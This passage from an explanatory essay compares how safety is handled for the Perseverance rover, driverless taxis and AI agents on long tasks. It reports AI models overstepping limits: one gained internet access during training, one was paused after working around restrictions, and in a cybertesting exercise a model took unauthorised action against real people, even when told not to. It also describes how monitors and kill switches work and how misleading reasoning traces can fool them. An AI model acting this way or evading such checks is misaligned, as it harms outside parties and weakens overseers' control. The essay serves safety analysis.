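Driverless taxis produce far more evidence than Mars missions. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who include Waymo staff, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The company has an interest in this result, but US regulators require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. A system can evidently be safe without the conditions that helped on Mars, but Waymo had to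 replace expert review of each trip with software that reacts by itself and a very large number of trips to learn from.

### AI agents on long software tasks

An AI agent given a long software task may write code, run it, search for information and use other programs for hours without anyone reading each step. It works too fast for the kind of review that a rover's plan receives. OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on how it tries to stop a model in time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the controls the company applies from training to public release.

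In one case in that document, a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the control system itself fails.

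The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to use the switch. In September the monitor was quick, and most of the delay came after a person became involved. A faster switch would have been enough only if that person also knew when to use it. JPL addressed this problem with rollback criteria for the scheduler, which defined in advance which results would count as bad. OpenAI's system now also stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This is closer to the rover's fault protection, which acts without waiting for a person to decide.

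Even 35 seconds can be a long time when many AI agents are working at once. OpenAI gives an example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. In 35 seconds, they could do about 97 hours of combined work, while Perseverance would travel about a metre and a half.

A wide range of possible actions is a harder problem. Hazelrig and colleagues point out that promises such as never driving blind at midnight make the rover's behaviour much simpler to predict. The mission had about 800 flight rules. As the landing approached, software could check about 60 of them, and people checked the rest. Handling that many rules is a lot of work, but it is possible because a rover has a fixed set of instruments and a short list of things it can do with them, whereas an agent that can write new programs has no comparable list.

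OpenAI deals with this partly by changing its safeguards as a model moves through three stages, with a safety review before each move. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for real work, it may have access to the internet, company messages, source code and internal systems. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend), filters and monitoring. Public release brings in far more users, some of whom want to cause harm.

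These stages resemble the scheduler's gradual introduction on Perseverance, but JPL ran its trials on the rover that would later use the software, under conditions close to normal work. Testing an agent in isolation gives little evidence of how it would behave with access to a company's messages. OpenAI accepts that tests before release miss things, so it pairs them with limited, monitored use that it can pause or roll back. It has already paused internal use of one persistent new model, after the model worked around restrictions in several incidents.

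Pausing a model doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. When the On Board Planner skips an observation, the scientists can usually request it again on the next sol, but nobody can retrieve a file that an agent has sent to an outsider. Agents therefore need to start with tasks whose effects people can reverse, such as changes to a copy of the code that no customer uses.

### How well can people predict an agent?

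The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise in which several models had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs with one model, Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

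A short test could miss a behavior that occurs in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, because five runs would all pass 31% of the time ((34/43)⁵ = 0.31). The other models together did it once in 79 runs, so even 50 clean runs would not be surprising. Engineers can rerun the rover's scheduler from the same conditions and get the same schedule, but two runs of an agent from the same starting point may end quite differently.

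Watching what a model does is more reliable than asking it what it would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let it continue or asked it directly about the target. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, given enough evidence, that continuing would harm a real person. But when allowed to continue, it did so in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence added. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between answers and behaviour.

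The researchers caution that a simulation may not match real use, particularly for models that suspect a test. They also note that operators would normally put such an instruction in the user's request or the model's standing instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it. But 3 in 25 is far too many for a limit that matters. AutoNav's calculations rule out any path through a keep-out zone, whereas an agent has to interpret a written limit as it does any other text. The limits that people most care about therefore have to be enforced outside the model, for example by a network it can't get past. AISI similarly says its own test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

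An AI agent's written reasoning helps people replay its decisions, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it can mislead them. Mythos 5 often concluded on bad grounds that its target was simulated, and across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the bad justification along with the action. Caspian's replays of AutoNav don't have this weakness, because AutoNav marks a path as too steep only when it has failed the tilt check.

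Reading the actions one at a time can also miss where they lead together. OpenAI describes a case in which each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. Perseverance's engineers review the whole sol's commands before uplink, so they can see where the sequence leads. The nearest equivalent for agents is software that monitors the whole run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored.

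People adapt how they supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that new users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is how a rover's team treats a long drive. Stepping in this way works only for problems that a person notices in time. Some users may also have grown tired of approving each step.

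### What each practice depends on

Like rovers, self-driving taxis have narrow software, but they operate around people. AI agents often work with nobody physically at risk, but their software is much broader.

| Practice | Conditions it needs most | What could replace a missing condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People set purpose and limits | Narrow software, and time for experts to write the limits | Barriers outside the software that block whole kinds of action |
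| Freedom grows in steps, with criteria for reversal | Results that return quickly, and early mistakes that hurt nobody | Trials on work that people can undo, or very large amounts of data |
| Operators replay decisions | Narrow software, and hours for experts to study the record | Many reruns from the same point, judged by what the machine did |
| The machine stops safely | Stopping is harmless, and nobody is nearby | A safe stopping point worked out separately for each kind of task |

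The safe stop is the practice people are most likely to copy without checking the conditions it depends on, because a stop button is easy to add. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new. Database engineers have long handled this by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. Someone has to build the equivalent for each kind of task before the agent starts. Otherwise, operators may hesitate to stop it for fear of making things worse.

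Setting limits carries over most easily, as long as something other than the model enforces them. It also takes the least human attention, since people write a limit once and it applies to every run. But somebody still has to decide what the machine is for. When JPL staff discussed replacing people with autonomy, Hazelrig and colleagues recorded one answer as "Have to have someone to put intent into the system."

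Replay is the hardest practice to transfer to general-purpose agents, for the reasons AISI found. Until researchers can read a model's internal workings reliably, operators would do better to rerun a doubtful case many times with one detail changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and count how often each outcome occurs. This takes days of expert work per case. JPL could spend that long on a strange schedule, but a company with millions of agent runs could do so for very few of them.

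Other high-stakes uses of AI can also give machines more freedom in steps, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a machine has run *n* times without a serious failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Perseverance's scheduler had covered about 700 sols by December 2025, which on this basis rules out a failure rate above about 0.4% a sol. A rate just under that would still mean about three serious failures in the next 700 sols. JPL's confidence therefore has to rest on fault protection and the other layers that would catch a bad schedule, as well as on the record.

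For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*. To show that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Taxi companies can eventually reach such distances, but nobody can wait for the data on rarer and larger disasters, so the case for safety there has to come from understanding how the system works. Aviation and nuclear power do this with safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a goal but says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

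AI companies also replace their models far more often than JPL replaces a rover's software. Perseverance's team could leave new driving features switched off for months while it tested them. When a company releases a new model every few weeks, each one starts with *n* close to zero, and users may keep giving it the freedom that the previous model's record justified.
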